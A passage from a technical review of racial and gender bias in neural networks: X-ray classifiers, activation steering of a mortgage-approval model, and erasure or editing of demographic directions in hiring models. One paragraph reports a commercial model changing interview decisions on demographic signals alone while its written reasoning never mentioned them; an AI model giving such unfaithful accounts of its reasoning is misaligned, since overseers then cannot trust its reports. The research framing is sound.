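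This suggests that the networks could keep race and disease largely separate, but it doesn't rule out a link. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the data varies along them, so it could miss a direction with little variation but a large weight in the prediction. Statistical tests also showed that the scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were distributed differently for Black and White patients.

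### Balancing the test set

Concern about race in X-ray models grew partly from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, in which Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported that classifiers more often classified ill patients as healthy if they belonged to under-served groups. Glocker and colleagues asked how much of this disparity came from the test data. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and 33% of their scans showed pleural effusion, compared with 41% for White patients.

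Such differences can produce a gap in error rates between racial groups even in a model that does not use race. Suppose a classifier misses disease in 30% of ill young patients and 15% of ill older ones, regardless of race. If half of the ill Black patients are young but only a fifth of the ill White patients are, the classifier misses disease in 22.5% of ill Black patients and 18% of ill White patients.

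To remove such effects, Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set, allowing scans to repeat, so that the racial groups had equal sizes, similar ages and the same rate of disease. They then compared the groups' false-positive rates at a single threshold, chosen to give a false-positive rate of 20% overall. For the label "no finding", a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy.

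| Dataset and label | White, before → after | Asian, before → after | Black, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, no finding | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | 21% → 21% | 19% → 21% | 16% → 18% |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | 22% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 15% → 16% |

The underdiagnosis gap for "no finding" disappeared in CheXpert and nearly disappeared in MIMIC-CXR, but a gap remained for pleural effusion. After resampling, the CheXpert model detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients, and the MIMIC-CXR model detected 80% and 85%. The CheXpert model was also worse at ranking Black patients' scans, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.87 for White patients. The MIMIC-CXR model missed more effusions in Black patients but had a slightly higher AUROC for them, so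 it also gave them fewer false alarms.

Resampling helps explain a gap, but the gap can still harm patients. In the example with two age groups, the hospital still misses disease in more of its Black patients. Resampling also can't correct biased labels. If doctors systematically missed a disease in one group, the labels would still contain those mistakes.

### How encoding relates to error gaps

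Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 groups of settings and three random starts. The labels were "no finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Probes on the last hidden layer predicted age, race, sex and the combination of sex and race far better than chance.

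The standard models also had error gaps for all four attributes. The largest was about 30 percentage points, between age groups. When Yang and colleagues balanced their test set by age, race and disease rate, some gaps shrank, including the racial gap for "no finding", but significant gaps remained.

The models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and cardiomegaly, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. Encoding therefore accounted for about one third to two thirds of the variation in these gaps. But a training setting could affect both encoding and the gap without one causing the other. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) makes a better-controlled comparison by adding a training task that varies how strongly models encode an attribute.

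Several repair methods worked well on new patients from the original hospital. In the standard cardiomegaly models, the share of missed cases differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and DANN closed this gap with little loss of AUROC. GroupDRO concentrates training on the groups with the largest errors, while DANN trains the network to make age hard to read from its activations.

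The repairs had drawbacks. When predicting "no finding", models with smaller error gaps between groups had larger calibration gaps, meaning that the same score corresponded to actual risks that differed more between groups. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age. Models with smaller error gaps also had lower average precision and F1 scores.

### What happened at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer reliably. For effusion and age, the fairness gap in Boston correlated almost perfectly with the gap in the new data (0.98). For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the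 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had negative correlations and three had positive correlations below 0.5.

A gap changes whenever a move affects one group's error rate more than the other's:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate) − (change in group 2's error rate)

In one example, a "no finding" model trained on CheXpert wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Reducing the gap on CheXpert would not have helped, because the new gap came from the change of dataset.

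This creates a problem for a developer who has several accurate models to choose from but data from only one hospital. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model, including picking the one with the smallest error gap. They tested the rules across 42 combinations of new dataset, label and attribute, measuring how far each rule's choice fell short of the fairest model available. Picking the model whose activations revealed the least about the attribute, as measured by a probe's accuracy, worked best. This internal measure, taken at the original hospital, predicted fairness elsewhere better than the original error gap did. Among the training methods, DANN produced the smallest average gaps in the new data.

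One possible reason is that biases can cancel out at the original hospital, as they did in the lending model that became unfair when applicants moved. A small error gap may depend on this canceling, whereas a model that encodes less about the group has fewer ways to become unfair when the patients change.

The statistical evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks. The comparison between the two rules has a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³, but a rank test on 42 cases per rule could not produce a value nearly that small. The p-value must have been computed from the 1,000 random resamples of those cases, and taking more resamples would make it even smaller without adding data from any more hospitals.

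### Different scores or worse rankings

A model's error rates can differ between groups because it is worse at telling ill from healthy patients in one group. They can also differ when the model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall. A shared threshold then produces more false alarms and fewer missed cases in that group. Within-group AUROC detects only the first problem, because adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change the order of its patients.

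Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested which problem is more common. They built 117 classifiers from nine pretrained image networks and 13 chest X-ray findings. They compared racial groups within each hospital, with four groups in MIMIC-CXR and three in CheXpert.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
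| Classifiers with a significant difference in false positives | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in false positives | 12 points | 6 points |
| Median difference expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

The groups with the fewest false positives also tended to have the lowest detection rates. Glocker and colleagues had seen much the same pattern in a few models, and this study extends it to many more networks and findings. The pattern also held for another 299 classifiers, including some built on a network with random weights, so such differences can appear even when the network has learned nothing about race or disease.

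Among patients of similar age, in the same hospital and with the same X-ray view, 88 of the 117 classifiers still had significant differences in false positives. Age alone therefore doesn't explain these differences, although this comparison did not equalise disease rates as Glocker and colleagues had done. The absence of significant AUROC differences doesn't prove equal ranking, because in MIMIC-CXR a difference typically had to exceed 0.08 to count as significant.

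Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers check the threshold for each group before retraining a model. They did not test this repair, and it would require the hospital to know each patient's group.

### Foundation models and the removal of demographic information

Many newer systems use a foundation model, a large pretrained network that developers adapt by adding a small classifier. One example is CheXzero, which was trained on X-rays paired with written reports rather than on disease labels. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a probe on CheXzero's activations could identify women with an AUROC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. Three radiologists did only slightly better than chance at identifying race.

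On a test set of 666 X-rays, CheXzero's rate of missed disease also varied more between demographic groups than radiologists' did. Some of those gaps are based on very few patients. If the test set had the same racial mix as CheXpert as a whole, it contained about 36 X-rays of Black patients, and only some of those would show any given disease.

Two later studies removed demographic information from foundation models and reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic, trained a new disease classifier on the remainder and measured how much AUROC fell.

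| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Loss of AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing a characteristic tended to reduce performance more when the characteristic was more strongly associated with the finding in the patient records. The strength of that association accounted for 51% of the variation in the performance losses, while how easily a probe could read the characteristic was a poor predictor of them. Removing race barely changed the AUROC gap between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

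That gap is hard to interpret because it is the difference between the best and worst of four groups, so chance alone would make it positive. Kim and colleagues report an interval of 0.027 to 0.183 for a typical gap of 0.069, but such an interval would exclude zero even if the model ranked all groups equally well. In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests on the same hospital's data, the median gap was 0.060, and chance alone would have produced a gap of about 0.046.

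Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured error rates instead. They used LEACE to erase linear information about sex, race and age from two foundation models, then trained new classifiers on CheXpert. For each group, the table shows how much more often the classifiers classified ill patients as healthy than they did in the largest group for that attribute.

| Group | BiomedCLIP, before → after | RAD-DINO, before → after |
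|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 → 5.4 points | 13.6 → 10.1 points |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 → 3.5 points | 6.9 → 5.1 points |
| Black patients | 9.5 → 4.4 points | 10.6 → 9.6 points |

Erasure lowered AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. The improvement for patients under 40 was consistent across three training runs, but the change for Black patients was too uncertain to count as an improvement. With BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the reference group to 3.5 points above it, so erasure made the model worse for them.

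The two studies are compatible if demographic information mainly shifts a group's scores up or down. Removing it could then change error rates at a shared threshold while leaving the rankings, and therefore AUROC, almost the same. The studies also used different hospitals and kinds of classifier, so testing this explanation directly requires measuring both error rates and AUROC on the same models.

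Neither method removed the attributes completely. After erasure, a small nonlinear network could still predict sex from RAD-DINO with an AUROC of 0.994, and Kim and colleagues could still recover race with an AUROC of 0.91. These results are consistent with Parikh and colleagues' suspicion that successful repairs on X-rays often remove attributes only partially. They also mean that an attribute could seem weakly encoded when measured with a linear probe, even though the model still contains nearly all the information.

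The rule that developers should pick the model that encodes race, sex and age least when choosing one to use at new hospitals comes from Yang and colleagues' 2024 experiments. These used linear probes on networks that the researchers had trained for each task. None of the 2026 studies tested the rule on foundation models. A developer using it on those models would have to check it against error rates from at least one other hospital.

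## Changing activations to see whether decisions follow

Correlations like those in the X-ray studies can't show that a network uses the race information it encodes, so some researchers change the activations and check whether the decision changes. They can remove part of an activation, add to it, or swap in a value from another input. Even if the decision changes, the network may not respond that way in ordinary use, because the altered activation may be one that no real input produces.

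### Swapping activations between sentences

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used swaps to study gender bias in GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. In their example, a drug acts on a disease directly but also gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. In GPT-2, the cause is a word in a sentence, and a neuron or other component is the intermediate step, like the aspirin.

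The researchers wrote prompts about 169 professions, such as "The nurse said that", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They then replaced the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype.

| Sentence | Probability of "he" | Probability of "she" | Ratio y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

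The ratio y divides the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by that of the other pronoun. Changing the word has a total effect of

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find out how much of this passes through a component, Vig and colleagues recorded the component's activation z for both sentences and swapped it:

direct effect = y(man, with z from "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

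indirect effect = y(nurse, with z from "man") / y(nurse) − 1

The direct effect excludes the component's influence because the component keeps its "nurse" value. The indirect effect comes only through the component because the sentence still contains "nurse".

The total effect averaged 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training. Swapping 4% of the neurons had as much effect as swapping all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

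Vig and colleagues also tested attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other words. Here they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. Swapping 10 of the 144 heads had the same effect as swapping all of them.

The other 134 heads still matter, because many of them reduce the effect. A few selected heads can match the whole network while the rest partly cancel each other out. In the small model, the effects of single neurons sum to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all the neurons change together, so testing neurons one at a time can miss those that matter in combination.

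The total effect also mixes bias with ordinary knowledge of English. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal chances after "nurse" would have a ratio of 1 there. If it preferred "he" after "man" as strongly as GPT-2 does, its total effect would still be 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1. Some components with large indirect effects may therefore carry information that the model needs to get pronouns right. The results for attention heads come from only 87 of 160 sentences. Vig and colleagues chose those 87 because GPT-2 showed the stereotype in them fairly clearly. Across all 160, the total effect was less than half as large.

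A strength of this design is that every swapped value comes from a real sentence, but the combination of old and new values can still be unrealistic. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple example. Suppose a network's ordinary activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Later layers may be unaffected by the difference, or they may respond in ways they never do to real inputs.

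### Equal approvals, different activations

GPT-2's stereotypes were visible in its outputs. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, studied a model whose lending decisions looked fair. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. One application in each pair had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans, from lists of 15 names each. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer Google model tuned to follow instructions, had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny. The researchers blocked all other answers and measured the model's confidence as

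M = (score for A) − (score for B)

so the model approves an application when M is positive.

Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs. Only the White-named applicant was approved in 12 of these, and only the Black-named applicant in the other 10. Chance could easily produce a gap this large (p = 0.83). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 points in favour of Black names to 0.75 points in favour of White names. M showed no significant difference either.

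Inside the model, the two sets of applications did differ. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) as the main channel between layers. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann took this total at the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and averaged the differences between the paired applications:

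μ = average of (h for the Black name − h for the White name)

The length of μ grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies race, learns to ignore it and finally suppresses it as a fail-safe.

At both layer 24 and layer 46, μ was about 1% as large as the activations it came from, so the growth in the race difference roughly matched the growth of the residual stream as a whole. A larger difference also doesn't necessarily have more influence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that the size of the activation difference did not predict how well steering worked.

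The drop in the last layer may also have a technical cause, because the software library Tripathy and Buckmann used normally reports that layer's activations after a step that rescales them. A shorter μ there is therefore weak evidence that the model removes race.

### Turning approvals into denials

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the activations:

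h′ = h + d × α × μ

Here d is +1 for a push towards the Black average and −1 for a push towards the White average, and α, which ranges from 0 to 40, sets the strength of the push. They tried the push at every second layer on 100 randomly chosen pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 White-named and 31 Black-named applicants.

Pushing the activations for the 32 approved White-named applicants towards the Black average, at α = 40 between layers 18 and 24, made Gemma deny almost all of them. Pushes in early or late layers had little effect.

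But at α = 40, the push is 40 times μ, the average difference between the paired applications. At layer 24, μ is about 1% as large as the activations, so the push is about 40% as large as the activation it alters. Changing the name does not move the average activation nearly that far.

A placebo test could show whether the direction of the push matters or only its size. Tripathy and Buckmann calculated μ again from pairs in which both names were White or both were Black. These placebo vectors flipped far fewer approvals, but they were much shorter, and the researchers mention no adjustment for length. If a placebo vector is one fifth as long as the race vector, it pushes the activations one fifth as far at α = 40, and a fair comparison would need α = 200 for the placebo.

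*Genesis Steering* (2026) describes this problem in a study of vectors that make models refuse or comply with requests. Longer vectors look more efficient for reasons unrelated to their direction unless researchers first scale all the vectors to the same length. The placebo result is good evidence that Gemma distinguishes Black from White names more than it distinguishes names within either group, but it doesn't show that the race direction has a special influence on mortgage decisions.

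An average can also hide variation among the pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as their average, as measured by the cosine between them. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report this measure. If the cosines were low, μ would poorly represent how a typical change of name affects Gemma's activations.

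### Race or general disruption?

Gemma denied most of the applications before any steering. Steering that simply disrupted its assessment of credit risk might therefore make denial more likely for every applicant. Tripathy and Buckmann planned four tests that can help distinguish this explanation from an association between Black names and credit risk.

| Applicants | Push towards | If Gemma links Black names with risk | If steering disrupts the assessment | Reported result |
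|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 White, approved | Black | Denials | Denials | Almost all denied |
| 31 Black, approved | White | Little change | Denials | Unclear |
| 68 White, denied | Black | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| 69 Black, denied | White | Approvals | Little change | Little change |

The last row is evidence against a simple association between race and risk. If pushing activations towards the Black average makes an applicant look riskier, pushing them towards the White average should make an applicant look safer, yet it produced few approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann describe this as an asymmetric latent bias, but general disruption of the model would produce the same result.

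The second row would be the most useful for telling the explanations apart, but the paper describes its results as though those applicants had been denied, and it never clearly states how many Black approvals became denials. Disruption would be the better explanation if pushing these applicants towards the White average also led to denials. If they mostly kept their approvals, the direction of the push would matter.

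Even then, the missing approvals in the last row might not mean that the bias is asymmetric. Suppose approved applicants have an M of 1, denied applicants have an M of −5, and a push raises or lowers M by 3. Pushing toward denial flips every approval, since 1 − 3 = −2, but pushing toward approval flips no denials, since −5 + 3 = −2. The flip rates are 100% and 0% even though the two pushes are equally strong. Comparing the average change in M across the four tests would avoid this problem.

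The answer letters could matter too, because "A" always meant approve and "B" always meant deny. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions about social norms, where A, B and C stood for taboo, normal and expected. They then changed which letter stood for which answer and applied the same vectors. In one arrangement, steering still raised the score of the original target letter by 3.00 relative to the original starting letter, but the score of the intended meaning fell by 0.33. On another task, the vectors mostly followed meaning.

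The mortgage vector comes from differences between names rather than answers, so it is less likely to contain a preference for one letter. But models do have such preferences. The version of Gemma without instruction tuning chose "A" for every applicant, whatever the credit risk. Repeating the steering test with the letters reversed would show whether steering makes the model deny applicants or just choose "B". Gao and colleagues also subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. Doing the same in Gemma would help measure how much steering disrupts the model in general.

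### Later layers and other models

Steering Gemma's late layers hardly changed its decisions, even though μ was longest there. To test whether the late vectors were just noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took μ from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added each one at layer 24. At α = 10, the vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals. They concluded that the model amplifies the race signal through the layers and that the late signal remains relevant to decisions.

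Vector length can explain much of this result. Layer 24's own vector needed α = 40 to flip almost all the approvals, so a vector pointing the same way but four times as long would have the same effect at α = 10. The researchers added the late vectors without rescaling them, and the layer 46 vector was probably much more than four times as long, since μ was only beginning to grow at layer 24. The test shows that a late-layer vector can change decisions when added at an earlier layer, but a random vector of the same length might also change them.

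Qwen2.5-14B also made fair decisions on the 1,500 pairs, and its race difference also grew through the layers. Steering flipped its decisions too, but it worked best on applicants with Black names, whereas in Gemma it worked best on those with White names. The layers sensitive to steering also came later than in Gemma. If both models had learned the same stereotype about race and credit from similar text, they would be more likely to show the same asymmetry. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the way a model suppresses race is specific to that model. The difference could also come from how each model's decisions break down under strong steering.

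In Llama-3.1-8B, outputs were again fair and the race difference grew, but steering did not reliably flip decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below 0.5, so the model would often have written something else if its answers had not been restricted to those two. Disruption of this kind could explain the denials in Gemma, but Tripathy and Buckmann report no such drop there, so any disruption must have been mild enough to leave the answer format intact.

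They also used sparse autoencoders to look for representations of race in Gemma. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a long list, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The researchers searched four layers for features whose activity differed between Black and White names after controlling for the financial details. The features with the largest differences had no recognisable connection to race.

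Race may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small. They may also have lost the difference altogether, since an autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately and a difference of 1% could easily fall within its error. The failure means an auditor shouldn't treat the absence of a "race feature" as evidence that a model ignores race, but it doesn't show how race affects lending decisions.

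### Successful interventions that mislead

A more general risk of large pushes is that they activate calculations the model never performs on real inputs. Liu and Chen (2026) studied this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved normally, but an intervention that pushed activations out of their usual range could activate the pathways. Liu and Chen could then turn the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

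Checking whether an altered activation looked normal did not help identify interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway. On a task where the model had to continue sentences about kings and queens with "he" or "she", these interventions tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen got a better check by limiting each neuron in the later layers to the range it had in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the preference for that answer disappeared.

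Liu and Chen also applied this check to models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. This is encouraging for steering studies, because those interventions included adding mean differences like μ. However, they multiplied the differences by at most 5, compared with 40 in the mortgage study. The check also detected hardly any of the planted pathways that used unusual combinations of neurons while keeping each neuron within its normal range. It would still be worth applying to the 32 flipped approvals, because a positive result would show that the denials depend on activity that doesn't occur in ordinary denials.

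### Effects on ordinary decisions

The original comparison of names already gives the best evidence about Gemma's ordinary decisions, because replacing a White name with a Black one changes every activation by exactly the amount that the new name produces. In mediation analysis terms, the comparison measures the name's total effect, which was close to zero on average.

A small effect could still have gone undetected. Suppose a push at α = 40 lowers M by 4, its effect is proportional to α, and M is spread evenly between 0 and 4 among approved applicants. A push at α = 1, the natural difference, would then lower M by 0.1 and reverse 2.5% of approvals, or about 10 of the 409 White-named approvals in the full sample. The observed difference was 2, but the confidence interval extends to about 11. The effect may not be proportional, though, because a large push may do something that a small one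 doesn't do at all.

The total effect can also be zero because opposite effects cancel out, like the two terms in the lending model. If one part of Gemma lowers the scores of Black-named applicants and another raises them equally, changing the name would reveal neither effect. Swapping the activations of one component at a time between paired applications could reveal both, and doesn't require multiplying anything by 40.

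*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) applied swaps of this kind to models' decisions about university admissions and hiring. The researchers identified a part of the activation that represents race, replaced it with the same part of the activation for another applicant, and checked whether the decision changed as predicted. At every university tested, swapping this part in a Gemma model produced the predicted admissions decision more often than swapping the whole activation or a random part.

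This supports the claim that the model can base admissions decisions on race without an exaggerated change to its activations. The comparison with random swaps matters because a swap that changes almost nothing scores well whenever the predicted decision matches the original. Training a method to find the part that changes decisions is still risky. Liu and Chen found that such a search readily uses hidden pathways if they exist. On their pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove neurons outside their normal ranges, 81% to 100% of the search's successes relied mostly on those pathways.

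Tripathy and Buckmann also found that changing Gemma's instructions or fine-tuning it slightly could bring out racial bias. The race information inside the model is therefore a security risk, even if it has no effect on ordinary decisions. A bank that tests a model once can't assume the result will hold after someone modifies the model or its prompt.

Interventions are easier to interpret when a model's outputs are already biased, because the test is whether an edit reduces an existing gap. The mortgage study had no gap to reduce. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, told several open models an applicant's race directly and found differences between Black and White applicants with the same credit score. In Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, these differences depended on the question. At low credit scores, the model offered Black applicants higher interest rates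 but was more confident about approving their loans. Editing the activations reduced the gaps across models by 33% on average without impairing overall performance.

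## Repairing generative models by removing directions or neurons

Steering experiments like the mortgage study change activations to test whether doing so changes the model's decisions. A repair also has to shrink an existing gap, preserve the model's other abilities and keep working when the prompt changes. Researchers have tried to repair language models and image generators by editing directions, neurons, weights and sparse autoencoder features.

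### Projection and affine editing

Suppose u is a direction of length 1 along which an attribute such as race varies, and v is an activation, so v · u is its value along u. To hide the attribute, an edit can give every input the same value c along u while changing v as little as possible. Moving v at right angles to u would enlarge the change without affecting v · u, so the smallest edit moves v along u only:

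v′ = v − (v · u − c) u

Setting c to 0 gives plain projection, which is the usual form of ablation. Affine editing sets c to the midpoint between the average activations r₁ and r₂ of two groups:

c = (r₁ · u + r₂ · u) / 2

For example, a layer with two neurons might have average activations of (8, 9) for one group and (5, 5) for the other. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 12 and 7 along u, with a midpoint of 9.5. The table shows what each edit does to one input.

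| | Activation | Value along u |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | (10, 5) | 10 |
| After projection | (4, −3) | 0 |
| After affine editing | (9.7, 4.6) | 9.5 |

Both edits remove the same information, because each gives every input the same value along u. Their results differ only by a constant shift. A probe can adjust for this shift, but the model's later layers learned their weights without it. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts 2 from the second number and outputs zero if the result is negative. Its output for this input is 3 before editing, 2.6 after affine editing and 0 after projection. Projection moves both group averages to (0.8, −0.6), so this neuron would output zero for typical inputs from either group.

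### What LEACE guarantees

If u points along the difference between the group averages, either edit makes those averages equal. The activations are then linearly guarded, meaning that no linear probe trained on them with a standard (convex) loss can predict the group better than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses this term for the central goal of linear erasure.

LEACE, the method used earlier to erase demographic information from X-ray models, reaches this goal with the smallest average squared change that any affine edit allows. For two groups, its formula reduces to

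x′ = x − δ × [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

where δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 5 and a covariance of 4, and only the first differs on average between groups. Projection onto the midpoint fixes the first neuron at a constant, an average squared change of 5 if the groups are equally large. LEACE keeps the part of the first neuron that the second one predicts, since that part has the same average in both groups. The average squared change is then only 1.8.

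The guarantee still allows a linear score to reveal a person's group. Suppose a score is −1 for nine out of ten people in group A and 9 for the tenth, while in group B it is 1 for nine out of ten and −9 for the tenth. Both groups average 0, but guessing the group from the sign of the score is right 90% of the time, and the AUROC is 0.81. A standard probe misses this pattern because its training loss heavily penalises the few large mistakes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also warns that equal averages don't make every linear score uninformative under AUROC.

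LEACE can leave nonlinear traces of group membership fully intact. If group A's activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and group B's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. The group can still be identified by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 1 for group A and −1 for group B. Patterns of this general kind allowed a small nonlinear network to predict sex almost perfectly from X-ray activations after erasure.

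Earlier work on word embeddings showed that removing a direction can leave bias behind. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods that had greatly reduced gender bias by their own definition of it, and concluded that they mostly hid the bias. It could still be recovered from the distances between supposedly neutral words. For example, removing a gender direction could make "nurse" equally similar to "he" and "she" but leave it close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser". A classifier trained on the embeddings could learn to use such clusters.

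### Hiring decisions under realistic prompts

A trace that survives a repair matters only if the model uses it, so researchers have to test the repair on the model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for CV screening in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real CVs from IT workers, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, and the main results are averaged over all four.

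With simple prompts like those in earlier studies, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a recruiter might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps in the study's averaged results reached 12 points.

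Whenever gaps appeared, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The commercial models' gaps stayed about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted phrases that might have encouraged this, such as the mention of people from all backgrounds in Meta's description. Training against discrimination may have overcorrected the models, though these experiments don't test that explanation.

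Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap under Meta's prompt, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning in those cases never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then applied affine editing to the open models. They computed the race and gender directions from an earlier study's synthetic decision scenarios rather than from CVs. For each direction, they took the difference between the group averages, divided each neuron's value by that neuron's standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. The edit moved activations along these directions to the midpoint between the group averages, at every text position and in every layer. Gaps usually fell below 1 point and always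 fell below 2.5 points.

The edit also worked when CVs only implied race. Some CVs listed an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed one at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Before editing, racial gaps reached 7.6 points in this test and another with a selective General Motors prompt. Colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but the directions came from a separate dataset with explicit demographic signals, so their success here suggests they capture something about race beyond particular names.

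The main side effect appeared on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Before editing | After editing | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 5% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 14% |

Plain projection worked on Mistral and Gemma-2 but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that their unusually large activations caused the failure. Size could matter because, as the two-neuron example shows, projection moves activations further when the midpoint is further from zero.

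In settings without bias, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points, so it did not simply make the models reject everyone. It is less clear whether the edited models still choose good candidates, because MMLU doesn't test this and the CVs have no correct answers. The prompts also generally lacked detailed job descriptions, and the study covered only two races and two genders.

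The edit doesn't provide LEACE's guarantee either, because dividing by the standard deviations changes the direction. If the groups differ by (4, 1) and the standard deviations are 4 and 1, the edited direction is (0.71, 0.71). Editing along it removes (2.5, 2.5) of the difference and leaves (1.5, −1.5), which a linear probe could still detect. The small remaining gaps therefore show that the edit removed much of what the decisions depended on, but they don't show that it removed every trace of race.

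### A race subspace that depended on the prompt

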